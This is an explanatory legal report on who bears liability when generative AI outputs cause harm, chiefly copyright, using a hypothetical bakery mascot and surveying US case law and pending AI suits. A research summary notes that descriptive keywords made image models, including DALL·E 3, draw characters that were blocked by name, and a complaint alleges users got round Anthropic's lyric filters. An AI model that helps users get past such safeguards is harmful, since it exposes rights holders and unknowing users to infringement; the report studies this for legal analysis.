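# Who Is Responsible for Harmful AI Outputs When Users Cannot See the Training Data

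## What users cannot see, and the tests for holding one party liable for another's act

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and code in response to written prompts. Some of these outputs cause harm, such as a picture that copies a protected work, a false statement that a real person committed a crime, or advice that injures whoever follows it. Several parties are involved in any such output. The developer chose the training data and trained the model. The deployer, often the same company, offered the model to others in a product or service. The user typed the prompt and received or published the result. Courts and legislators have to decide which of them is liable, and so far they have mostly used rules developed for photocopiers, video recorders and file-sharing networks.

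The old rules are hard to apply because the developer can inspect the training data and the user nearly always cannot, so the user has no sure way to tell a new output from a copied one. This report calls that gap in knowledge the epistemic asymmetry. It most disadvantages the unknowing user, a person who neither sought the harmful output nor could reasonably have foreseen it. Much of the dispute is over copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge the training itself, but a growing number concern outputs.

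### The shop owner's fox

Suppose a bakery owner wants a mascot. She opens a design website, which runs an image model licensed from an AI company, and types "friendly cartoon fox baker, striped scarf". The site returns a near copy of the hero of a foreign children's series, which never aired in her country and which she has never seen. She likes the fox, prints it on a thousand paper bags and hands them out to customers. A month later, the studio that owns the character writes to demand money.

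The AI company is the developer. It collected the training images or picked a dataset that someone else had collected. It could have searched the captions for the character's name, removed the pictures it found, and tested prompts to see whether the model still produced the fox. The design website is the deployer. It can't see the training data unless the AI company grants access, but every prompt and picture passes through its servers, so it could have rewritten the prompt or compared the picture with a list of known characters. The shop owner is the user. She knew her prompt and saw the result. She alone decided to print it, and she could have run a reverse image search or hired an illustrator.

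Her bad luck is plausible. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether five image models and one video model would draw 50 popular characters when the prompt left out their names. The generic words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. In the main tests, naming the character produced a recognisable picture for about 60% of the characters, and a 60-word description without the name did so for about 48%. The keywords that worked best were the ones that appeared most often beside the character's name in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 blocked prompts that named Mario or Batman but drew both from descriptive keywords.

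The researchers started from a character and searched for words that would make the model produce it, so their numbers don't measure how often a user with no character in mind gets one. Their 50 characters are also famous, and most users would recognise Mario and stop. The bakery's fox has to be common enough in the training data for the model to reproduce it, but obscure enough where the shop owner lives that she doesn't recognise it. A character well known in one country and unknown in another would meet both conditions.

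### From the drawing to the paper bag

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the route from the studio's drawing to the bakery's bag as a supply chain with eight stages. People create works. Someone turns the works into digital files, and someone gathers the files into a training dataset. A developer trains a base model on the dataset. The same developer or another firm may then fine-tune the model, training it further for a narrower purpose. A company deploys the model inside a service, and users generate outputs with it. Developers also align the model, adjusting it based on ratings of prompts and outputs. The order is loose, since alignment happens before and after deployment, and outputs can become training data for a later model.

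The chain matters for liability because different actors run different parts of it, and information is lost between them. LAION, a non-profit, assembled the image dataset used to train the model Stable Diffusion, but it published only a list of captions and web addresses, from which the trainers had to fetch the pictures. Many datasets carry no record of where each item came from. Lee and colleagues point out that scraping the web on this scale makes such records harder to keep, and that an open licence on a whole dataset does not show that anyone licensed the works inside it. So the AI company may hold hundreds of pictures of the fox with no record of who drew it, and the design website has even less information. The shop owner, like most users, sees only the generation stage.

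Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines its outputs, until the model predicts its training material well. The weights mostly retain general patterns, such as what foxes and scarves look like, but they sometimes also retain a particular item, such as one drawing among billions. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model's weights hold a piece of the training data in some form, from extraction, in which that piece reappears in the outputs. Lemley and Cooper compare memorisation to a loaded die, which can land on other faces but almost always lands on one. Researchers have extracted almost the entire text of the first Harry Potter book from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B.

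Researchers infer memorisation from a model's outputs because nobody can read it directly off the weights. For text, they conventionally require a match of at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, since a shorter match may be coincidence. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build models typically don't know what a model has retained or where. This reduces the developer's advantage over the shop owner. The AI company can look up whether the fox was in the dataset, at least if the captions name it. But to find out whether the model memorised the fox, the company has to prompt the model for it, and with so many images it would need a reason to try that one.

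Scholars disagree about what memorisation means in law. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is itself a copy of it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) rejects that view, arguing that memorised material is often generic or only weakly protected and that the copyright risk lies in outputs. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy inside a model only where the work is easy to extract. The shop owner does not need to settle this dispute, because the model did output her fox.

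But she cannot check it against its source. Lee and colleagues call a model open if its makers publish both the weights and information about the training data, semi-closed if they publish only the weights, and closed if they publish neither. With a closed model, she has nothing to search. A published dataset would hardly help, since it may have billions of entries and she doesn't know the character's name. Her picture may also differ slightly from every picture in the dataset. A reverse image search could find the fox if the studio has put similar pictures online, but an empty result would prove nothing.

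### Infringing a copyright without knowing it

Direct liability is responsibility for one's own wrongful act. In US copyright law it has two elements, which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). The claimant must own the work, and the defendant must have violated at least one of the owner's exclusive rights, which include reproducing the work and distributing copies. Neither element refers to the defendant's state of mind. A shop owner who prints a thousand bags with the fox on them and hands them out has therefore reproduced and distributed the work, regardless of what the owner believed about the fox.

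A user's ignorance can reduce the damages she owes. A copyright owner who registered the work in time may claim statutory damages without proving any loss. Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act normally sets these between $750 and $30,000 per work, but a court may reduce them to as little as $200 if the infringer was unaware of the infringement and had no reason to suspect it.

Infringement still requires copying, so a person who draws the same fox without any contact with the original does not infringe. Lawyers call this independent creation. Claimants seldom have a witness to the copying, so they usually prove it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are alike. The shop owner never had access to the fox, which seems to be a complete defense, but her picture came from a model whose training data included it. In *Pye v. Mitchell* (1978) the Ninth Circuit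 held that a defendant may be liable for copying from a third party who had copied from the claimant. The National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) suggests that this reasoning may apply to a person who prompts a model trained on the work. No court had decided the point when that article appeared in March 2026, and a statistical model is not obviously a "third party" in the sense the judges meant.

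Both sides also need to know whether pictures of the studio's fox were in the training set, the studio to prove access by way of the model and the shop owner to prove independent creation. Only the developer can look, and it isn't a party to their suit, though either side could try to force it to produce records. If the records never arrive, the court may infer copying from a close enough resemblance, and the shop owner then loses on a question she had no means of investigating.

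When a machine makes the copy, US courts also require volitional conduct, meaning that the direct infringer is the one whose act caused the copy. The requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), in which a court refused to hold an internet provider directly liable for copies that its system stored automatically after a subscriber posted them. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a case about remote digital video recorders, the Second Circuit attributed volition to "the person who actually presses the button" rather than to the machine's owner.

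On that reasoning, the shop owner made the copy because she clicked the button. But a person using a photocopier has already chosen what will come out, and she had not. The National Law Review contrasts the button cases with the US Copyright Office's view on a separate question, whether users own what they generate. The Office compared prompting a model to giving an artist general instructions for a commission. If the shop owner had too little control over the fox to be its author, perhaps she also had too little to be the one who copied it. A user who types in the character's name could hardly make this argument. Even for the shop owner, it covers only the picture on the screen, because she decided to print the bags, which was volitional conduct on any view.

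Whether the bakery's owner infringed also matters to the AI company and the design website. Secondary liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else commits directly, and the Ninth Circuit noted in *Napster* that it does not exist without a direct infringer. The studio may try to sue the AI company or the design website as a direct infringer. To hold either one liable for what the bakery did, the studio must first prove that the owner infringed, even if she did so innocently.

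### Products with lawful uses

The US Copyright Act contains no general rule on secondary liability. Judges developed one from common law principles, case by case, as new copying technologies appeared. They considered what a party knew, what it controlled and whether it induced the infringement. Courts applied the tests below before March 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that a provider's mere knowledge of infringement cannot make it contributorily liable. That ruling displaced the knowledge-based test for contributory infringement. It kept the rules on inducement and on products with lawful uses, and it did not change vicarious liability, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

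In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Sony Corporation of America v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), Universal and Disney sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, because some buyers taped the studios' programmes. Most owners recorded a programme to watch it once at a later hour, and the Court classed this "time-shifting" as fair use. Sony's only contact with its customers was at the sale, so any liability had to rest on constructive knowledge, meaning what Sony should have known about the habits of some buyers. Five of the nine justices rejected liability on that basis. Borrowing from patent law, they held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", whether or not buyers actually use it lawfully on a large scale.

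An image generator is capable of substantial noninfringing use, since most of the foxes it draws will infringe nothing. An AI company that sold copies of its model and had no further part in what buyers did with them could cite *Sony* in its defense if one of those foxes infringed a studio's copyright. *Sony* is harder to apply to a hosted service like the design website, which stays involved after the sale by receiving each prompt and returning each picture.

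A generator also differs from the Betamax in where the copied work comes from. The studios relied on *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), in which the U.S. Supreme Court had held a film producer liable for selling an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* to dealers, who arranged for its public showing. The Court distinguished that case because the producer had supplied the work itself, whereas Betamax buyers recorded whatever the studios chose to broadcast. The fox came from the model, not from the shop owner, and in this respect a generator that has memorised a character looks more like the *Ben Hur* film than like the recorder.

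### Knowledge, and control with profit

Napster ran a free service through which people swapped music files. The files stayed on users' computers, but Napster's servers kept a searchable list. As many as 87% of the files may have been copyrighted. The record companies sued on two theories, and the Ninth Circuit thought both would probably succeed.

Contributory infringement required that a defendant knew or had reason to know of the direct infringement and materially contributed to it. Under *Sony*, a general awareness that people could abuse the system was not enough. An operator became liable once it learned of specific infringing material on its system and failed to remove it. The recording industry's trade body had notified Napster of more than 12,000 infringing files, and some were still available. Napster also contributed materially, because users could not have found and downloaded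 the music as easily without its software and index.

A party was liable for vicarious infringement if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it, even if it did not know about the infringement. The *Sony* defence did not apply. Napster reserved the right to close any account and could search its own list for infringing titles. It had a financial interest because its future revenue depended on the number of users, and the available music attracted them. The Ninth Circuit added that a company with a right to police its system must exercise that right "to its fullest extent" to escape vicarious liability.

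When the shop owner typed her prompt, the studio had not yet contacted the AI company or the website. Neither had specific information about this infringement, so a contributory claim would probably fail. The studio's best reply is that the AI company had pictures of the fox on its own disks and therefore had reason to know. *Napster* does not settle whether possessing billions of unexamined files amounts to knowledge of any one of them. If a second bakery received the same fox a month later, after the studio's letter had arrived, both companies would find a contributory claim much harder to defend against.

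On the vicarious claim, control is easy to show because the website can refuse prompts, screen pictures and close accounts. The AI company can do much the same if it hosts the model. Profit is harder to show because the studio would have to establish that the availability of infringing pictures attracts customers. That might be true of the service as a whole, but the shop owner wanted a picture of a fox, not the studio's fox in particular.

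The judges in *Napster* also remarked that the company, its users and the record labels had equal access to the infringing material, because all of them could type a song title into the same search function. All the parties in that precedent could therefore check what the system held, but the shop owner and the studio have no search function for a closed model's training data.

### Inducement

Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that worked without Napster's central index, so they could not tell which files people were copying or when. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a unanimous Supreme Court held that this ignorance was no defence if the companies had meant their users to infringe. An inducement claim requires that the defendant showed, in words or conduct, an intent to bring about infringement, that it distributed a device suitable for infringing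 use, and that people who received the device did infringe. If all three are proved, the defendant is liable even if the device also has lawful uses.

The Court found ample evidence of intent. Both companies had gone after former Napster users, a known source of demand for infringement. Neither had tried to build a filter. Both sold advertising, so their income rose with the volume of use, and most of the use was infringing. StreamCast's chief technology officer had described getting sued as a goal because of the publicity it would bring. The Court said that the advertising model alone would not have justified inferring unlawful intent. It added in a footnote to the *Grokster* opinion that a failure to filter cannot support liability if the product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent.

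The bakery's case has no such evidence. The shop owner wanted an original mascot, and neither company encouraged her to want anything else. The website's lack of a filter for cartoon characters would not be enough by itself. If the website's advertisements had used well-known characters as a selling point, the studio would have the basis for a claim. It would not need to prove that the shop owner had seen the advertisements, because the Court treated such messages as evidence of the distributor's purpose. A distributor with that purpose is liable for the infringements that result, which might include a copy made by an innocent user even if the company was trying to attract people who wanted copies of well-known characters.

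*Grokster* did not make clear whether a party that knew of infringement but did not induce it could still be liable, and appeals courts continued to assume it could. In the Ninth Circuit, according to Morgan Lewis, an online operator was liable if it actually knew of specific infringing material, could take simple measures against it and kept providing access. This gave a developer good reason to act on the studio's letter but less reason to search the training data before any letter came, because a search might give it the knowledge required for liability.

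### Aiding and abetting

For the many harmful AI outputs that don't involve copyright, such as dangerous advice, the nearest general doctrine of secondary liability is aiding and abetting, which the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute for letting the Islamic State recruit and raise funds on their platforms. The justices took three elements from an earlier case, *Halberstam v. Welch*. The person the defendant helped must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in wrongdoing. And the defendant must have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong itself. Strong proof of knowledge can make up for weaker proof of assistance, and vice versa. Together, the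 elements must show "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the other person's wrongful act.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the family's claim. The platforms were open to everyone, and their recommendation algorithms treated all content alike. The complaint rested on their failure to remove users, which the Court called "passive nonfeasance", and the family had identified no duty to remove them. A statute that imposed such a duty on AI developers would weaken that part of the reasoning, although the Court added that even with a duty, inaction so remote from the attack would not have counted as knowing and substantial help. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects", according to a summary by the law firm Akerman, so its reach beyond terrorism cases and social media is debatable.

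In the case of the fox, the assistance was very substantial, because the model drew the whole picture, which is far more than any platform did for the nightclub gunman. But a claim for aiding and abetting would almost certainly fail under *Taamneh*, because the two companies had almost no knowledge of the wrong. Neither had heard of the bakery's bags or wanted a copy to appear on them. The doctrine assumes that the wrongdoer knows what she is doing and that the helper has at least some idea of it. The shop owner didn't know the fox was a copy, and only the developer could have found out, by searching data it had no particular reason to search.

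## Cox v. Sony and the claims against OpenAI and Anthropic

Before 2026, copyright owners who sued over a chatbot's outputs often made two incompatible claims. They mainly claimed that the AI company had infringed directly, because its system produced the copy. In case the court decided that the user had made the copy, they also claimed contributory infringement, arguing that the company had known and had helped. This second claim treated users as infringers, although the copyright owners had not sued any users.

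It also raised a question that *Napster* leaves open in the case of the bakery's fox, which is whether a developer has reason to know about a copy because the original was somewhere in its training data. In 2025 federal judges in California and New York allowed fallback claims to proceed, but they found that the company had knowledge on different grounds.

### Filters as evidence of knowledge

Eight music publishers, including Concord and several companies in the Universal group, sued Anthropic, alleging that it had trained its Claude models on their song lyrics without permission and that Claude repeated the lyrics to users. They listed 500 songs. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, dismissed their contributory and vicarious claims but let them try again. Both are claims of secondary liability, which requires a direct infringer, and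 the publishers had not identified one. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, they had alleged only that unidentified users "might" ask Claude for the lyrics. At the hearing they seemed to accept that they or their investigators had typed at least some of the prompts in their complaint. Judge Lee did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as a third party's infringement. A copyright owner who asks for a copy has arguably consented to it, so such a prompt would be an odd basis for a claim.

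The publishers' amended complaint relied on Anthropic's guardrails, the filters meant to stop Claude from returning lyrics. The publishers alleged that Anthropic had built the guardrails after finding specific cases in which Claude reproduced their songs, and had collected prompts and outputs containing the lyrics to improve them. They also alleged that Anthropic received a notice whenever a prompt set off the guardrails, and that it had studied how users got round them. In the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Lee held that these allegations amounted to actual knowledge of specific infringements. Anthropic said the allegations were untrue, but a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must accept the claimant's facts and ask only whether they would support a claim, so Judge Lee could not resolve that dispute at this stage.

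The company's own guardrails had become the best evidence against it. A developer that had no filter and never read its logs would have left the publishers with much less evidence. Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but it requires deliberate steps to avoid learning something one already believes is very likely, so merely not looking would seldom qualify.

Judge Lee's reasoning also had little to do with training data. It rested on prompts and outputs, which a deployer can see as well as a developer can, and on users having asked for lyrics. A filter for song titles or a cartoon character's name would not flag "friendly cartoon fox baker, striped scarf".

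She also let the vicarious claim proceed. Anthropic had disputed only whether it had a direct financial interest in the infringement, and she found the publishers' allegations on that point sufficient at this stage. They alleged that customers paid Anthropic both when they requested lyrics and when Claude produced them, and that the lyrics made Claude more attractive.

### A reason to investigate

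The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Daily News, other newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, followed in 2024. Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York refused to dismiss their contributory infringement claims in April 2025.

Judge Lee had applied a strict test that required actual knowledge of specific infringing material. Judge Stein had to follow the Second Circuit, which asked whether the defendant knew or had reason to know of infringement. The claimant did not have to show that the defendant knew of any specific infringement, but a general awareness that somebody might infringe was still not enough. Courts looked at whether the defendant had investigated or had reason to investigate.

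The news organisations alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft knew they were training on the publishers' copyrighted articles. Widely publicised reports had described users extracting protected text from the models. OpenAI representatives had spoken about disagreements inside the company over copyright. The Times had also told both companies that their tools infringed its work. Judge Stein concluded that, if all this was true, the companies at least had reason to investigate and uncover infringement by users.

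He also accepted the broader argument that the companies knew their copying would store huge numbers of articles in the models and that the models would "inevitably" display some of them. This comes close to treating possession of the training data as knowledge of the outputs, and it would help the studio that owns the fox. But Judge Stein contrasted the case with one in which Amazon had not known that the claimant had any rights in the works. The publisher of the Times is well known, but the AI company that supplied the bakery's design website may never have heard of the studio.

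He was also more willing than Judge Lee to believe that real users had infringed. The Times had attached more than a hundred pages of outputs to its complaint, and he thought these and the press reports made infringement by users plausible. On a related claim, OpenAI argued that the outputs either named the articles or came from prompts quoting large parts of them, so any user would know where the text came from. If OpenAI was right, the examples are poor evidence about users who don't know they are getting copied text.

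OpenAI and Microsoft also invoked the *Sony* rule on products with lawful uses. Judge Stein thought it was too early to apply the rule, and he read it as not affecting liability for material contribution. He also considered a chatbot factually different from a Betamax, because OpenAI answers every prompt and because the companies had allegedly supplied the works themselves, as the film producer did in *Kalem*.

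In December 2025 Judge Stein applied the same reasoning to a suit by Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, Mashable and other websites. Stein (2025) repeated in *Opinion & Order* that a claimant need not show that the defendant knew of specific infringements, and found it enough that Ziff Davis had pointed to publicised cases and many examples of infringing outputs. On a separate claim about the removal of copyright notices, OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained such outputs. Judge Stein replied that if ChatGPT produced copies for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly produced them for other people. Judge Lee had left almost the same point undecided nine months earlier.

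### The Supreme Court's ruling

In 2013 and 2014, Sony Music and other record companies sent the internet provider Cox Communications more than 163,000 notices alleging that its subscribers were sharing songs through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy that began with polite requests and ended with the loss of the account. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, by the law professor Ochoa (2026), reports that Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement in those two years, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement, decided that the infringement was wilful, and awarded $1 billion, a little under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the vicarious verdict and ordered a new trial on damages. It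 upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had known which accounts were infringing and had kept them connected to avoid losing revenue.

The Supreme Court reversed that finding on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use the service to infringe. A claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored the service to it. Inducement means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Serving a customer despite knowing that the customer will infringe is not enough to prove intent.

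Justice Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that Congress usually says so when it wants such liability. The Court had recognised inducement in *Grokster* and the rule about lawful uses in *Sony*. Both have counterparts in the patent statute, and the majority was unwilling to go further. Cox had discouraged infringement, however feebly, by sending warnings and suspending accounts, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

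Sony Music had a good argument from another statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The Act's "safe harbors" protect online services from liability for users' infringements only if the services have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. Sony Music argued that Congress would have had no reason to offer this protection if a service that kept serving known infringers was not liable in the first place. Justice Thomas answered that the safe harbors only create defences, and that a service doesn't become liable by failing to qualify for one.

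Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but rejected the majority's limit of two forms of liability. In her view, *Sony* and *Grokster* had left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting as the Court described it in *Taamneh*. She would have let courts infer intent when a defendant acts knowing what is substantially certain to follow. Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified only a connection, and Cox could not tell whether the next infringer would be a parent, a child or a neighbour. Some connections served whole universities or smaller internet providers. She also warned that internet providers now had little reason to comply with the safe harbors.

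Her approach would have been riskier for an AI company than for Cox. A chatbot's operator receives each prompt, produces the answer and can record both under the customer's account. If a user has asked for the same song lyrics ten times and received them each time, the company can be nearly certain that an eleventh request will produce them again. The fox would remain a hard case, because nobody at the company would know that the picture was a copy.

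Ochoa criticises the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. A service provider may learn that a customer is infringing and then has to decide whether to keep serving that customer. Judge Stein had relied on the same difference when he declined to apply *Sony* to ChatGPT. Justice Thomas discussed neither this difference nor the lower-court decisions that had applied the knowledge test for more than fifty years. Ochoa does call the ruling clear and fairly easy to apply.

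The reasoning in Cox v. Sony extends well beyond internet access. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), it will now be harder to hold technology companies liable for infringement by their users, including users of generative AI. The report also notes that Congress could amend the Copyright Act if it wants a different rule.

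After *Cox*, the AI company behind the fox no longer has much reason to avoid searching its training data for fear of what it might learn. But the studio's letter also carries much less legal weight. If the company reads the letter, finds the fox in the data and keeps generating foxes for other bakeries, it still has not induced infringement, and its model still has many lawful uses.

The knowledge test still applies in trademark law for now. In *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a supplier is liable if it keeps supplying a party it knows or has reason to know is infringing a trademark. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to challenge that rule. Until they succeed, a studio that has registered its fox as a trademark may have a better contributory claim under trademark law than under copyright law.

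### The fallback claims collapse

On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told the New York court that *Cox* barred the contributory claims of four news companies, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. The Times had brought two such claims, one over infringement by ChatGPT's users and another accusing Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's own copying. In *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026), filed on 25 June, the Times offered to drop the claim about users. It asked for permission to rewrite the claim about Microsoft to fit *Cox* by arguing that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to infringe and had supplied tools tailored to infringement. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, which follows AI copyright cases, quoted the proposed complaint in *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). In that complaint,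 the Times alleged that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI, given it access to copyrighted works through the platform, and arranged for the Times's articles to feature disproportionately.

In August, Judge Stein refused to let the news organisations add a new contributory infringement claim, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). He also dismissed with prejudice their existing claims over infringement by users, so they cannot bring them again. *Cox* had abolished one theory of liability without creating any new ones. The Times and the Daily News could have pleaded inducement and tailoring from the beginning, and letting them switch now would have meant reopening the exchange of evidence about Microsoft's intent. The ruling was therefore about timing, and Judge Stein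 did not decide whether Microsoft had induced infringement.

Ziff Davis lost its active contributory claim on the same terms. Judge Stein had earlier paused its claims over newer models, including GPT-5, and he dismissed the contributory claims among them without prejudice. Ziff Davis may be able to bring those claims again, but it would now need evidence of inducement or tailoring.

The authors suing over their books have not given up their own contributory claim against Microsoft. They argue that the "bespoke" supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI was a service tailored to infringement. In a motion filed in September, Microsoft (2026) replied that it had tailored the machine to training language models, not to infringement. The authors had themselves alleged that OpenAI could have trained on licensed or public-domain books, which it could have done on the same supercomputer. Microsoft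 is arguing its own case, but its argument is hard to answer if *Cox* means what it appears to mean, because a machine that can process any text has lawful uses even if OpenAI is its only customer.

The publishers suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company, also dropped their contributory claims. Concord and its fellow publishers had abandoned their secondary claims against Anthropic before the Times dropped its own, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Concord has also brought a second suit against Anthropic over the company's own conduct, namely allegedly downloading songs from pirate sites. The film studios suing the image generator Midjourney are defending their claims, arguing that *Cox* leaves claims of intentional promotion intact, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

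The lawsuits against OpenAI and Anthropic therefore never produced a finding on what either company knew about its users. Judges Lee and Stein had ruled only that the allegations were sufficient to proceed, and the claims ended before the plaintiffs had to prove them. None of these rulings settled whether a person who receives copied text from a chatbot has infringed copyright.

### Two claims that survived

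In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors accuse the chip company of training language models on pirated copies of their books and of helping its customers to infringe. NVIDIA distributes the NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that other companies use to build and train their own language models. The toolkit allegedly included scripts that located a dataset called The Pile, downloaded it and prepared it for training. The authors allege, but have not yet proved, that The Pile contained their books. NVIDIA argued that its toolkit, like Cox's internet service, was a general-purpose product with many lawful uses. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), the authors had aimed their claim only at the scripts, and in May 2026 the judge accepted that the scripts plausibly had no non-infringing use.

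Much therefore depends on whether the court considers the whole AI system or one part of it. Almost any system has lawful uses as a whole, so a claimant will do better by isolating a part that has none. NVIDIA can fairly reply that The Pile also contains a great deal of text that did not come from pirated books, and that the judge was only testing the allegations. The shop owner can't isolate such a part, because the model that drew the fox also draws every other picture on the design website, and no separate component produces that character. An add-on trained to draw one protected character and nothing else would be closer to NVIDIA's scripts.

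*Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter* is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. A photographer's company sent Twitter, now X, more than a hundred notices about pictures on the site and allegedly got no response. On 31 March 2026, six days after the Supreme Court's decision, a federal court in California let the company's direct, contributory and vicarious claims proceed. The judge wrote in a footnote that *Cox* was different because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit infers that a company with an active compliance programme is safer than one that ignores specific notices.

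That may be sound advice, but the footnote is legally weak, because the Supreme Court said that knowledge combined with too little action is not enough, and doing nothing differs from doing too little only in degree. Ochoa reads *Cox* to mean that even a provider that knows of specific infringing files does not induce infringement unless it takes some affirmative step to promote it. Still, if other courts follow *Grecco*, the studio's letter would regain some of its value. An AI company that ignored it would be in Twitter's position when the next bakery received the fox. Complying would be harder for the AI company than for Twitter, which can delete a photograph. The AI company would have to stop its model from producing the fox in response to prompts that never name it.

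### Who made the copy

Without the fallback claim, plaintiffs must rely almost entirely on their main claim, direct infringement. That claim requires neither knowledge nor intent, so *Cox* doesn't affect it. Ziff Davis, for example, sued OpenAI for direct infringement both for copying its articles in training and for reproducing them in outputs, and OpenAI did not ask Judge Stein to dismiss either claim at the pleading stage. The dispute over outputs will depend on whose volitional conduct made the copy, the company's or the user's.

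CNN has sued the AI company Perplexity, whose "answer engine" responds to questions in prose, accusing it of infringing the network's stories, videos and images. According to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*, Perplexity has asked a federal judge in New York to cut the case down substantially, arguing that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts.

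*Netcom* and *Cartoon Network* give the argument some support, since neither court blamed the owner of an automatic system for the copies it made. But the customer in *Cartoon Network* chose a programme and received it. Someone who asks Perplexity what happened in an election has not chosen a CNN article and may not know that the answer repeats one. The system produces that wording because of choices its operator made. The newspapers suing OpenAI rely on this point when they allege that the company decides, through its training techniques, what its models output.

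OpenAI's terms of use also make it harder for the company to disclaim responsibility for its outputs. Ziff Davis alleged that the terms purport to transfer ownership of each output to the user. Judge Stein, ruling on the claim about missing copyright notices, held that this was enough, if proved, to make an output a distribution of a copy and not just a display. A company that transfers ownership of a text to a customer will have trouble arguing that the customer made it.

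After *Cox*, users have more to lose from this dispute. While the knowledge test applied, a developer could still be liable even if a court found that the user had made the copy. Now the same finding could free the developer and leave the user as the only infringer to sue, unless the claimant can prove inducement, tailoring or vicarious liability. If Perplexity's argument succeeds, and courts extend it to image generators, the studio might have no realistic claim over the fox except against the bakery.

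Vicarious liability is the most likely way around this result, because it does not require knowledge of the infringement and *Cox* did not address it. The Supreme Court had declined to review the Fourth Circuit's finding that Cox did not profit directly from infringement, since its subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. A chatbot sold by flat subscription looks much the same. Vicarious liability is easier to apply to a service that charges for each request, as Anthropic allegedly did for lyrics, and Ochoa thinks some courts will also apply it to services funded by advertising. But Concord dropped both its vicarious and contributory claims, so its suit will not test the theory.

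The rest of Concord's lyrics case concerns Anthropic's own copying and its defence of fair use, the US exception that permits some unlicensed uses, but the outputs remain just as hard to deal with. According to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, the judge at a fair use hearing called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of outputs were at issue.

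Claimants need evidence of what ordinary users receive, since their own tests show only what a model does for someone trying to extract a work. OpenAI has that evidence in its logs. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence in the New York cases, ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which OpenAI and the news organisations had agreed to, ended that continuing duty in October, with some exceptions. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that almost all the conversations were irrelevant to the case and that users expected privacy. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

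The news organisations could therefore search conversations they had no other way to see, but only after two years of litigation. The bakery's owner would instead need the AI company's training records, and a dispute over a thousand paper bags would hardly justify the cost of obtaining them.

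## Disney v. Midjourney: inducement and short prompts

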